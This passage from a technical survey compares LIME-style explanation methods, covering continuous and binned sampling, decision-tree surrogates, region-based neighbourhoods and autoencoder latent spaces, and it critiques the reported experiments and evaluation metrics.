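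They also say that removing the bins makes explanations less sparse, so the number of attributes has to be reduced. In a representation with a separate column for every bin, LIME drops all the bins that the explained row is not in. Little changes for someone reading the package's output, because both settings give one coefficient per attribute and show ten by default. C-LIME has no such limit, and for a linear black box it returns a weight for every attribute the model uses.

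Sokol and colleagues' bLIMEy ("build LIME yourself") divides an explainer into an interpretable representation, a sampler and a surrogate. Users can replace each part, but their choice for one restricts the others. Users who remove the bins should also replace the sampler with one that draws points near the explained row. The new sampler has to reach places where the black box's output changes, or the surrogate has nothing to fit. In an example with 150 samples around one iris flower, some samplers had difficulty reaching the nearest boundary between classes.

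The same design allows a compromise for tables, in which an explainer first draws raw rows near the explained one and then looks up their bins. It never has to make up an age for the bin "over 28, up to 37", which removes one source of random variation. The coefficients still measure differences between bins, but among people similar to the explained person.

### s-LIME: replacing on and off with a dimmer

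Drawing samples near the explained input raises a different problem for pictures. Because each segment is either kept or hidden, the closest altered copy of a photograph with 20 segments still hides one whole segment. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, identify this as one of two reasons why very local LIME explanations fail. The other, which GLIME also corrects, is that LIME draws its samples without regard to the kernel width and weights them afterwards, so a narrow kernel leaves almost none of them with any influence.

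They demonstrate the breakdown with a random forest trained on wine data. At a kernel width of 0.1, every LIME coefficient was zero. At 0.75 and 100, the coefficients were nonzero, but the attributes came in a different order. Binning was off in this test, so the failure came from separate sampling and weighting, not from Boolean features.

The smoothed version, s-LIME, removes both causes. It lets each entry of the vector take any value from 0 to 1, and the width $\sigma$ controls the sampling directly. For pictures and time series, each entry comes from an even distribution between $1-\sigma$ and 1, and all samples have equal weight. The conversion back to an input blends the original with a baseline:

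$$h_x(z')_u = (1 - z'_j)\,x_0 + z'_j\,x_u$$

Here $u$ is a pixel in segment $j$, $x_u$ is its original value and $x_0$ is the baseline, which is black in the experiments. An entry of 0.9 dims the segment by a tenth instead of hiding it. With $\sigma = 0.1$, every segment in every sample keeps at least 90% of its brightness.

Gaudel and colleagues do not bin tabular data. Their sampler adds a small Gaussian change to each raw value, and the conversion is $x + z'$. This is the same as C-LIME, apart from a limit on the number of attributes.

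As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the gradient of the black box with respect to the new entries. For a picture with a black baseline, the chain rule gives

$$\beta_j \to \sum_{u \in J_j} x_u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in segment $j$. The explanation thus shows how the output would respond to slight dimming. That can differ a great deal from the effect of hiding the segment. If a network remains certain that it sees a ball until the ball is more than half dimmed, a very local s-LIME explanation gives the ball no weight, while hiding it would change the prediction completely.

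Gaudel and colleagues compared the two methods, each at the width that gave it the best average $R^2$. For a readable black box, recall is the share of the attributes it used that the explanation named. Compas is a dataset about criminal defendants.

| Data | Black box | s-LIME $R^2$ | LIME $R^2$ | s-LIME recall | LIME recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
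| Compas | neural network | 0.79 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Compas | decision tree | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | neural network | 0.97 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Diabetes | decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | AlexNet | 0.84 | 0.55 | – | – |

The higher $R^2$ values result partly from the design, because a smooth function is closer to a straight line over a smaller region. The recall figures are better evidence, since they compare each explanation with the attributes the model used. On Compas, LIME missed about half of the attributes in a logistic regression, and s-LIME found them all.

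The advantage disappears for decision trees, whose output is constant almost everywhere. A small enough neighbourhood therefore contains no change to explain, and every s-LIME coefficient becomes zero. Gaudel and colleagues recommend explaining such models with a wider neighbourhood or with rules. s-LIME also excludes text, because a text model cannot take half a word as input.

The user still has to choose $\sigma$, and one value may not suit every input. For three time series explained on the same deep network, the best values were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. Gaudel and colleagues found that the value with the highest $R^2$ also tended to identify the right regions, so users can choose $\sigma$ by comparing $R^2$.

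### Decision trees as surrogates

Another option is to use a decision tree as the surrogate instead of a linear model. When fitted to raw values, the tree places its own cuts where the black box's output changes and predicts the average output within each resulting region. With three cuts, it exactly reproduces the earlier model that uses only age and returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which no surrogate fitted to LIME's zeros and ones can do.

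Trees also represent interactions. In the earlier example, an interaction between age and income gave LIME's default coefficient for age a misleading sign. A tree that splits on age and then on income has four leaves, one for each combination, and gives the correct output in each.

Sokol and colleagues compare the two approaches on the half-moons data, at a point they chose because the decision boundary bends around it. LIME without bins gave the two attributes weights of −1.10 and 0.69, and its boundary put part of one class on the wrong side. The tree produced a readable condition: the class is blue if the first attribute is at most 0.265 or the second is above 0.609. This example shows that a tree can do better, but one hand-picked point isn't enough to establish how often it does.

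*LIMETREE* (2025), by Sokol and Flach, develops the idea for black boxes with several classes. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, and their explanations may conflict. LIMETREE fits one tree whose leaves hold the probabilities of all the classes of interest. For a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99%. The tree showed that hiding three segments other than the ball would change the prediction to "golden retriever", a combined effect that a list of separate weights would not state.

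LIMETREE can reproduce the black box exactly, but only under certain conditions. The black box must always return the same output for the same input, and each vector of zeros and ones must correspond to exactly one input. The guarantee then comes in two strengths:

- For explanations read from the tree's structure, such as its rules, the method finds the vector with the fewest zeros that reaches each leaf. It sends the matching input to the black box and stores the answer in the leaf. If a leaf requires the first and third of three segments to be hidden, the stored answer belongs to the picture that still shows the second. It may be wrong for the picture with all three hidden.
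- For every possible combination, the tree needs a separate leaf for each vector. With $d'$ components, that means $2^{d'}$ leaves, or 256 for eight segments and more than a million for twenty.

The second guarantee has limited value, because a tree with one leaf per vector simply lists the black box's prediction for every vector, without simplifying anything. A program can search this list for useful examples, such as the smallest change that alters the prediction, but the list covers only pictures made by hiding these segments.

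Binned tables fail the second condition because many different rows share each vector. Training the tree on raw values avoids this merging, but no finite set of samples can guarantee an exact match everywhere.

Sokol and Flach tested the method on three image datasets and two tables. The basic tree reproduced the black boxes more faithfully than LIME did, even at two thirds of its maximum depth. Storing the black box's exact answers in the leaves worked well for images but worsened the fit for tables, where one row had to stand for many. Full trees matched the black boxes perfectly on images but not on tables, as the theory predicts.

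These results provide little evidence about trees on raw values, because the experiments on tabular data used quartile bins and zeros and ones. The comparison of complexity also favours the trees. For the wine data, which has 13 attributes, two thirds of the maximum depth is about nine levels, which allows up to 512 leaves, while LIME describes each class with 13 coefficients.

*LIMETREE* reports a pilot study in which eight people, most with a background in machine learning, answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. But all eight found LIME easy or very easy to use, and found it difficult or very difficult to extract explanations from the tree by hand. The study is too small to settle which method people should use, but it gives a reason to doubt that people understand an explanation well just because they find it easy to use.

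Trees also approximate slanted boundaries poorly, because each split tests a single attribute. Suppose the output is 1 when one attribute exceeds another, and both are spread evenly over the same range. A tree that makes four columns and cuts each once has eight leaves and still misclassifies about 6% of the area. Halving that error takes twice as many leaves. A linear surrogate gets the direction right with two coefficients.

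### Using regions to choose the neighbours

*MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) uses bins to choose which rows belong in the neighbourhood, and raw values for the explanation. For each attribute, the method compares the values in the training data with the black box's predictions and estimates a slope around every point. It then groups points with similar slopes, values and data density, and merges groups that are too small. Within each resulting interval, the prediction changes at a roughly steady rate.

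To explain a row, MASALA collects the training rows that share its interval on every attribute and fits a linear regression to the black box's predictions for them. It reports the regression's slopes, which describe how the predictions change within that region, whereas LIME compares the region with everything outside it. Because MASALA uses real rows, it also avoids impossible values such as negative capital gains.

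Anwar and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts how long aircraft engines will last and another that predicts air temperature at Heathrow Airport. The error is the difference between the surrogate's and the black box's predictions for the explained row, averaged over 20 rows. Consistency is 1 when repeated explanations are identical.

| Method | Engine error | Engine consistency | Weather error | Weather consistency |
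|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, width 0.1 | 70.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| LIME, width 1.0 | 66.95 | 0.73 | 4.66 | 0.94 |
| MASALA | 35.94 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

MASALA is perfectly consistent because it computes the intervals once and draws no random samples for an explanation. Its engine error is about half of LIME's. Error measured at a single row is weak evidence, though, because a surrogate can match the black box there and still have the wrong slopes. In the weather results, LIME at width 0.1 matched the black box perfectly by this measure, yet its coefficients varied widely between runs.

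Like binning, MASALA can also leave few rows for the regression. The engine data have 24 attributes, so even two intervals for each would make almost 17 million boxes for about 46,000 records. Because sensor readings are related, more rows will share a box than they would by chance, but a row with an unusual combination of values may still have few neighbours. MASALA also finds its intervals one attribute at a time, so it can miss a change in behaviour that appears only when two attributes change together.

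## Using a learned latent space

Several variants of LIME try to get realistic neighbours from an autoencoder, whereas MASALA relies on real rows. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt inputs are close to the originals. The list is called the input's code, and its numbers are coordinates in a latent space. Ten numbers can't store a photograph of a flower pixel by pixel, so the networks have to rely on regularities in the training pictures, such as all the petals having the same colour.

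With an ordinary autoencoder, a point between two codes may decode to nonsense. Schockaert, Macher and Schmitz (2020), in *VAE-LIME*, describe how a variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem. Its encoder returns a normal distribution for each input instead of a single point, and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input, $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution for input $x$, and KL measures how far that distribution is from a standard normal one. The second term packs the codes together around zero. Nearby points then decode to similar inputs, and a random point usually decodes to something plausible.

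Here, "latent space" means a space of learned coordinates, which usually mean nothing to a person. *Decision Boundary Approximation* (Vlassopoulos, 2019) instead uses the term for LIME's own vectors of zeros and ones, whose entries a person can usually interpret. Learned coordinates also differ from the continuous entries in s-LIME, each of which still belongs to one visible segment.

### Changing only the distance

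An autoencoder can replace LIME's measure of closeness and leave the rest of the method almost unchanged. Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, do this for tables:

1. Train an autoencoder on the black box's training data, adding a little noise to each row and asking for the clean row back.
2. Draw a large pool of artificial rows from a Gaussian, once, and encode them all.
3. To explain a row, encode it and keep the pool rows with the nearest codes. Give each one a weight that falls with its latent distance.
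4. Fit a linear regression to the black box's outputs for those rows, using the original attributes.

ALIME was tested on small neural networks trained on three medical datasets with 155 to 699 patients each. In the plots, ALIME has a higher $R^2$ than LIME, a smaller error at the explained row and coefficients that vary less over ten runs.

These results don't show that the autoencoder caused the improvement, because ALIME also discards distant samples, while the LIME it was compared with keeps them all. A fair control would apply the same cut-off using ordinary distance. The stability test also used only one randomly chosen patient.

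ALIME still draws its neighbours from a Gaussian, so they are no more realistic than LIME's. Many will be unlike any patient in the autoencoder's training data, which for the hepatitis dataset included only about 108 patients. Training does little to control where the encoder places such neighbours in the latent space.

### Drawing neighbours from a decoder

VAE-LIME uses the latent space to generate neighbours. It encodes the row being explained, draws new codes from a Gaussian around that code, and decodes them into full rows. The black box scores these rows, and a linear regression on them gives the explanation, with more weight on rows whose codes are close to the original. Default LIME draws each attribute separately, so on the Adult data it produces neighbours who are female husbands. A good VAE trained on that data would produce few of them.

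Schockaert and colleagues applied VAE-LIME to a model that predicts the temperature of hot metal from a blast furnace, whose sensor readings are strongly related. In their plots for 50 predictions, VAE-LIME has smaller squared errors and a higher $R^2$ than LIME. However, they calculated these measures on each method's own samples, and the VAE's samples may be easier to fit because they are more alike. VAE-LIME's surrogate was also closer to the black box's output for the explained row. This comparison is fairer, but like MASALA's error, it tests each surrogate at only one row.

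Realistic neighbours also have a drawback that none of these measures would detect. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading and the black box uses only one of them. Every realistic row has equal readings, so weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as weights of ½ and ½, or 0 and 1. A penalty on large coefficients would select ½ and ½. LIME samples the sensors independently, so it gives the unused one a weight of about zero.

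The problem can arise even when no two attributes are identical. For codes $z$ near the explained row's code $z_0$, the decoded rows and a linear surrogate's predictions for them are approximately

$$\hat{x} \approx \hat{x}_0 + J(z-z_0), \qquad \beta^\top\hat{x} \approx \beta^\top\hat{x}_0 + (J^\top\beta)^\top(z-z_0)$$

where $J$ contains the decoder's slopes. Apart from the constant, the samples determine only $J^\top\beta$, which has one entry per latent coordinate. With 30 attributes and five latent coordinates, that gives five equations for 30 coefficients. The penalty, or slight curvature in the decoder, settles the rest. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the model reads shouldn't use such neighbours. They are more suitable for asking how the prediction changes across conditions the furnace can actually reach.

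LioNets (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) uses the black box itself as the encoder. It works only on neural networks, because it needs the values in the last layer before the output. It adds noise to those values, and a separately trained decoder turns each altered set of values back into an input. The network scores the decoded inputs, and a ridge regression fitted to these inputs and their scores gives the explanation.

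The reason for using the penultimate layer is that a network may ignore differences that look large in the input. In a toy network with six inputs, one LIME neighbour was 0.38 away from the original input, but its four values in that layer matched the original's to within 0.01.

The table compares the methods on held-out data from four tasks. A weight counts as untruthful if changing the attribute doesn't affect the output in the way the weight implies.

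| Task | LIME error | LioNets error | LIME untruthful weights | LioNets untruthful weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 0.0130 | 0.0001 | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Hate speech | 0.0260 | 0.0021 | 46.3% | 48.5% |
| Engine needs maintenance | 0.0651 | 0.0014 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Engine's remaining life | 0.0488 | 0.0162 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

LioNets' surrogates had errors about 3 to 200 times smaller than LIME's, but about 36% of the weights were untruthful for both methods, averaged over training and held-out data. The way LioNets makes neighbours probably explains much of the difference in error. The spam network has 500 units in its penultimate layer, and LioNets first makes 1,500 neighbours that each differ from the original in one unit. The network's output is likely to be almost the same for all of them, so even a surrogate that always returned the same number could have a small error.

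Unlike neighbours made by deleting words, LioNets' neighbours may contain words that are missing from the original text, so the explanation can suggest words to add. For one comment that the network gave a 46% probability of being hate speech, adding a suggested word for a religious group raised the probability to 62%. In a spam example, adding a suggested word changed the probability by only 0.02 percentage points.

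The decoder also makes mistakes. When it rebuilt one test message, it dropped the words "each", "even", "never" and "reason", and added "for", "it" and "the", so the neighbours of this message are neighbours of a different one. Mollas and colleagues found decoders harder to train for word embeddings. For hate speech, they had only 998 comments in total, so they trained the decoder on the test comments as well.

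### Explaining with attributes that the user chooses

VAE-LIME and LioNets give weights to the black box's inputs or to words. For a photograph, the same approach would give weights to individual pixels, which mean little to a person. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the user choose yes-or-no attributes, such as "smiling" or "blond".

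LIME's usual sampling of zeros and ones doesn't work in a learned latent space. LIME can switch off a segment of a photograph by painting over its pixels, but it has no similar rule for switching off a smile, because many different codes decode to unsmiling faces and a 0 for "smiling" doesn't select one of them. Setting a latent coordinate to zero doesn't remove a feature either, because in a VAE zero is roughly that coordinate's average value. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that binary sampling needs a map in both directions between codes and binary vectors, which the latent space doesn't provide.

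Their version of LIME, LIME-ATT, therefore draws continuous codes:

1. Train a VAE on the pictures, and label some of the pictures with the chosen attributes.
2. For each attribute, fit a logistic regression that predicts it from a picture's code.
3. Draw codes from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviations of the training codes. Decode each one into a picture and record the black box's probability for it.
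4. Weight the samples by their latent distance from the explained picture, and fit a linear model that predicts the black box's probabilities from the predicted attributes.

The same researchers' main method, DBA-ATT, explains the nearest part of the black box's decision boundary, much as Local Surrogate does. It finds where the decision changes along each line between the explained picture's code and the code of a nearby training picture from the other class. It then samples codes around the closest of these points, in the directions that change the chosen attributes, and fits a logistic regression to the black box's decisions to get the coefficients.

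To have a known answer, they generated pictures of flowers from five numbers: petal length and width (PL and PW), sepal length and width (SL and SW), and colour (C). A flower belongs to class A if

$$0.33\,(PL+PW+C) < 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.33\,(PL+PW+SL) > 0.4$$

and to class B otherwise. An image network learned the classes with 98.75% accuracy on test pictures, so its boundary must lie close to these two flat surfaces.

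Over 50 test flowers, DBA-ATT's coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with those of the nearest surface, compared with 0.57 for LIME-ATT. A similarity of 1 means that the coefficients have the same proportions. LIME-ATT's surrogate had an $R^2$ of only 0.22. DBA-ATT's direction reached the boundary after a latent distance of 0.6, compared with 1.0 for LIME-ATT, but this measure favours DBA-ATT because it tunes its sampling to minimise that distance. LIME-ATT fits probabilities around the explained picture and was never meant to describe the boundary.

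On CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, the two methods gave much more similar results. The black box separated smiling women from everyone else. Over 30 faces, the average distance to the boundary was 2.0 for DBA-ATT and 2.1 for LIME-ATT. Both methods found that the network was sensitive to blurriness, which is unrelated to the class. Blurriness covers the whole picture, like the sepia tint that LIME's super-pixels could not express, so being able to detect it is an advantage of user-chosen attributes.

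Both methods also gave weight to an open mouth. This is weaker evidence of a fault in the network, because smiling people often open their mouths and the latent direction for one attribute may include some of the other. Vlassopoulos and colleagues warn about this mixing. If every man in the labelled pictures has short hair, the attribute "male" will partly mean short hair.

### Readable features without a decoder

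In many cases, people can compute readable features from an input but can't rebuild the input from those features. A list such as "smiling, no hat, arched eyebrows" does not determine a photograph. Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, adapt KernelSHAP to this situation. Their method needs only a one-way map $h$ from inputs to readable features:

1. Mix parts of the explained input with parts of background inputs. Record the black box's output for each mixture, and use $h$ to find its readable features.
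2. Form KernelSHAP's usual combinations of present and absent features, but from the readable features.
3. Estimate the black box's output for each combination from the mixtures in step 1, giving more weight to those with similar readable features.
4. Fit KernelSHAP's regression to the estimates.

For a combination $u$ and mixtures $z_i$, the estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat{f}(u) = \sum_i \frac{e^{\pi(u,\,h(z_i))}}{\sum_k e^{\pi(u,\,h(z_k))}}\; f(z_i)$$

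where $\pi$ measures closeness. Latent SHAP has no autoencoder of its own, and its "latent background dataset" is the set of mixtures. If $\pi$ is LIME's exponential kernel, as the paper specifies, it lies between 0 and 1, so the closest mixture gets at most $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of the farthest. The estimates will then stay near the overall average, and the resulting Shapley values will tend to be too small.

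The paper's main test would not detect this shrinkage, because it measured cosine similarity, which does not depend on size. Explanations ten times too small would get the same score. The test used a logistic regression with eight inputs, and $h$ was principal component analysis, which rewrites the inputs as new combinations and can be reversed exactly, so KernelSHAP could compute the correct explanations for comparison. With 200 background rows, Latent SHAP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the correct ones over 500 test cases.

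For photographs, Bitton and colleagues trained a classifier to predict CelebA's "attractive" label, and a second network to recognise 39 other attributes. They compared the results with SHAP's pixel explanations, not with LIME. Latent SHAP's values agreed with the correlations between the attributes and attractiveness in the labels, but this isn't good evidence that the values explain the classifier, which may have learned something else. Increasing the number of background pictures from 50 to 150 moved "high cheekbones" from the seventh most important attribute for one face to outside the top nine. *Toward practical human-interpretable explanations* (2025), the journal version, adds tests on artificial shapes, language and cybersecurity.

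### A separate linear map for every row

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Explanations Go Linear*, avoid both decoders and sampling around the explained row. Their method, ILLUME, is for tables whose attributes people can already read. A neural network takes a row $x$ and returns a matrix $W(x)$, which turns the row into latent coordinates. One logistic regression, fitted to the whole dataset, then predicts the black box's decision from those coordinates:

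$$z_r = \sum_j W_{jr}(x)\,x_j, \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_r \beta_r z_r, \qquad \psi_j = \sum_r \beta_r W_{jr}(x)$$

Here $p$ is the black box's probability and $\psi_j$ is the weight of attribute $j$ in the explanation. The coefficients $\beta_r$ are the same for every row, but the weights $\psi_j$ are local because $W(x)$ differs from row to row. Training places two rows close together in the latent space if their attributes and the black box's outputs for them are similar. It also discourages $W(x)$ from changing much between similar rows.

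Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 real datasets, using three kinds of boosted-tree model as black boxes. Their faithfulness score measures how well the similarity between rows' explanations matches the similarity between their predictions. ILLUME and SHAP both scored 0.66, and LIME scored 0.23. For stability between neighbouring rows, ILLUME scored 0.96, LIME 0.98 and SHAP 0.37. These are averages of each method's best result on each dataset, so a user who doesn't search for the best settings may get worse results.

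ILLUME is also fast. On synthetic data with 64 attributes, it took 8 seconds to train and then about 0.005 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 28 seconds per explanation. But on the same data, the logistic regression predicted the same class as the black box for only 73% of rows. For the others, ILLUME uses the explanation of a nearby row on which the two models agree, which is a serious weakness if the explained row is unusual.

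### When the encoder changes the explanation

All these methods make explanations depend on a second trained model. The encoder's training data affect which cases it can represent. A VAE that has seen few people over 90 may rebuild a 95-year-old as someone younger, and LIME would then sample around that younger person. Reconstruction error causes the same problem for ordinary cases. With standard training, the flower VAE preserved the black box's predicted class for only 74% of test pictures. Vlassopoulos and colleagues raised this to 90% by saving the VAE at the point in training where rebuilt pictures best preserved the black box's probabilities. They explained only pictures that kept their predicted class when rebuilt, so their results don't cover the other 10%.

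The number of latent coordinates also affects which samples count as close. LIME-ATT sets its kernel width to $0.75\sqrt{l}$, where $l$ is that number. If the training codes have the standard normal spread that a VAE aims for, the weighted samples are centred at a fraction

$$\frac{2}{2+0.5625\,l}$$

of the way from the average code to the explained one. The flower VAE has 10 coordinates, which gives 26%. The VAE for faces has 100, which gives about 3%, so LIME-ATT's explanations of faces describe the network's behaviour around an average face much more than around the explained one. Someone who added coordinates only to get sharper pictures would also make the explanations less local.

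Few experiments change the latent space while keeping the black box fixed. Bitton and colleagues ran a similar experiment, adding noise to the map from inputs to readable features. With noise below 15% of each feature's standard deviation and more than 100 background rows, the similarity to the correct explanation was between 0.78 and 0.90. Random noise is a mild test, though, because a badly trained encoder may make the same mistake every time.

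Vlassopoulos and colleagues also removed the VAE by giving the explainers the five flower measurements directly. LIME's similarity to the nearest surface rose from 0.57 to 0.67, and their own method's rose from 0.86 to 0.91. They conclude that the results depend mostly on the explanation methods, more than on the VAE or the image network. This is plausible, but the experiment also replaced the image network with the true class rule, so it can't isolate the effect of the VAE.

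Piaggesi and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they tried several encoders on the same black boxes. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the correct weights on synthetic data. In the last column, 48 of the 64 attributes had no effect.

| Method | 4 attributes | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.588 | 0.476 | 0.181 | 0.077 |
| ILLUME, encoder trained without the black box's outputs | 0.603 | 0.479 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
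| ILLUME, without the stability penalty | 0.503 | 0.393 | 0.181 | 0.081 |
| One linear map for all rows | 0.289 | 0.226 | 0.163 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.420 | 0.267 | 0.102 | 0.054 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

With four attributes, a latent method can do much better or much worse than LIME, depending on the encoder. With 16 or more, every method does badly. Training the encoder without the black box's outputs made little difference on these data, but it lowered ILLUME's faithfulness from 0.66 to 0.40 on the real datasets. The researchers also tried between 2 and 32 latent coordinates, but their measure of sensitivity combines the effect of this choice with the effects of other settings and of changing the black box. They compared the quality of the explanations but did not measure how much one row's explanation changes with the encoder, so two encoders with the same average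 score could still lead to different explanations for a particular applicant.

A direct test would use several encoders to explain one frozen black box's predictions on the same inputs. Retraining an encoder with only a new random seed would give a baseline for noise, as rerunning LIME did in Patel's experiment. Researchers could then vary the training data, the number of coordinates and the reconstruction error one at a time. They would need to compare explanations in the same readable attributes, since the coordinates of different encoders don't correspond. They would also need to keep the neighbourhoods about equally wide, for instance by matching how much the decoded inputs differ from the original, because the effect of a fixed kernel-width rule depends on the number of coordinates. The artificial flowers would suit this test because their class rule is known, so researchers could tell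 whether a new encoder had made an explanation better or worse.
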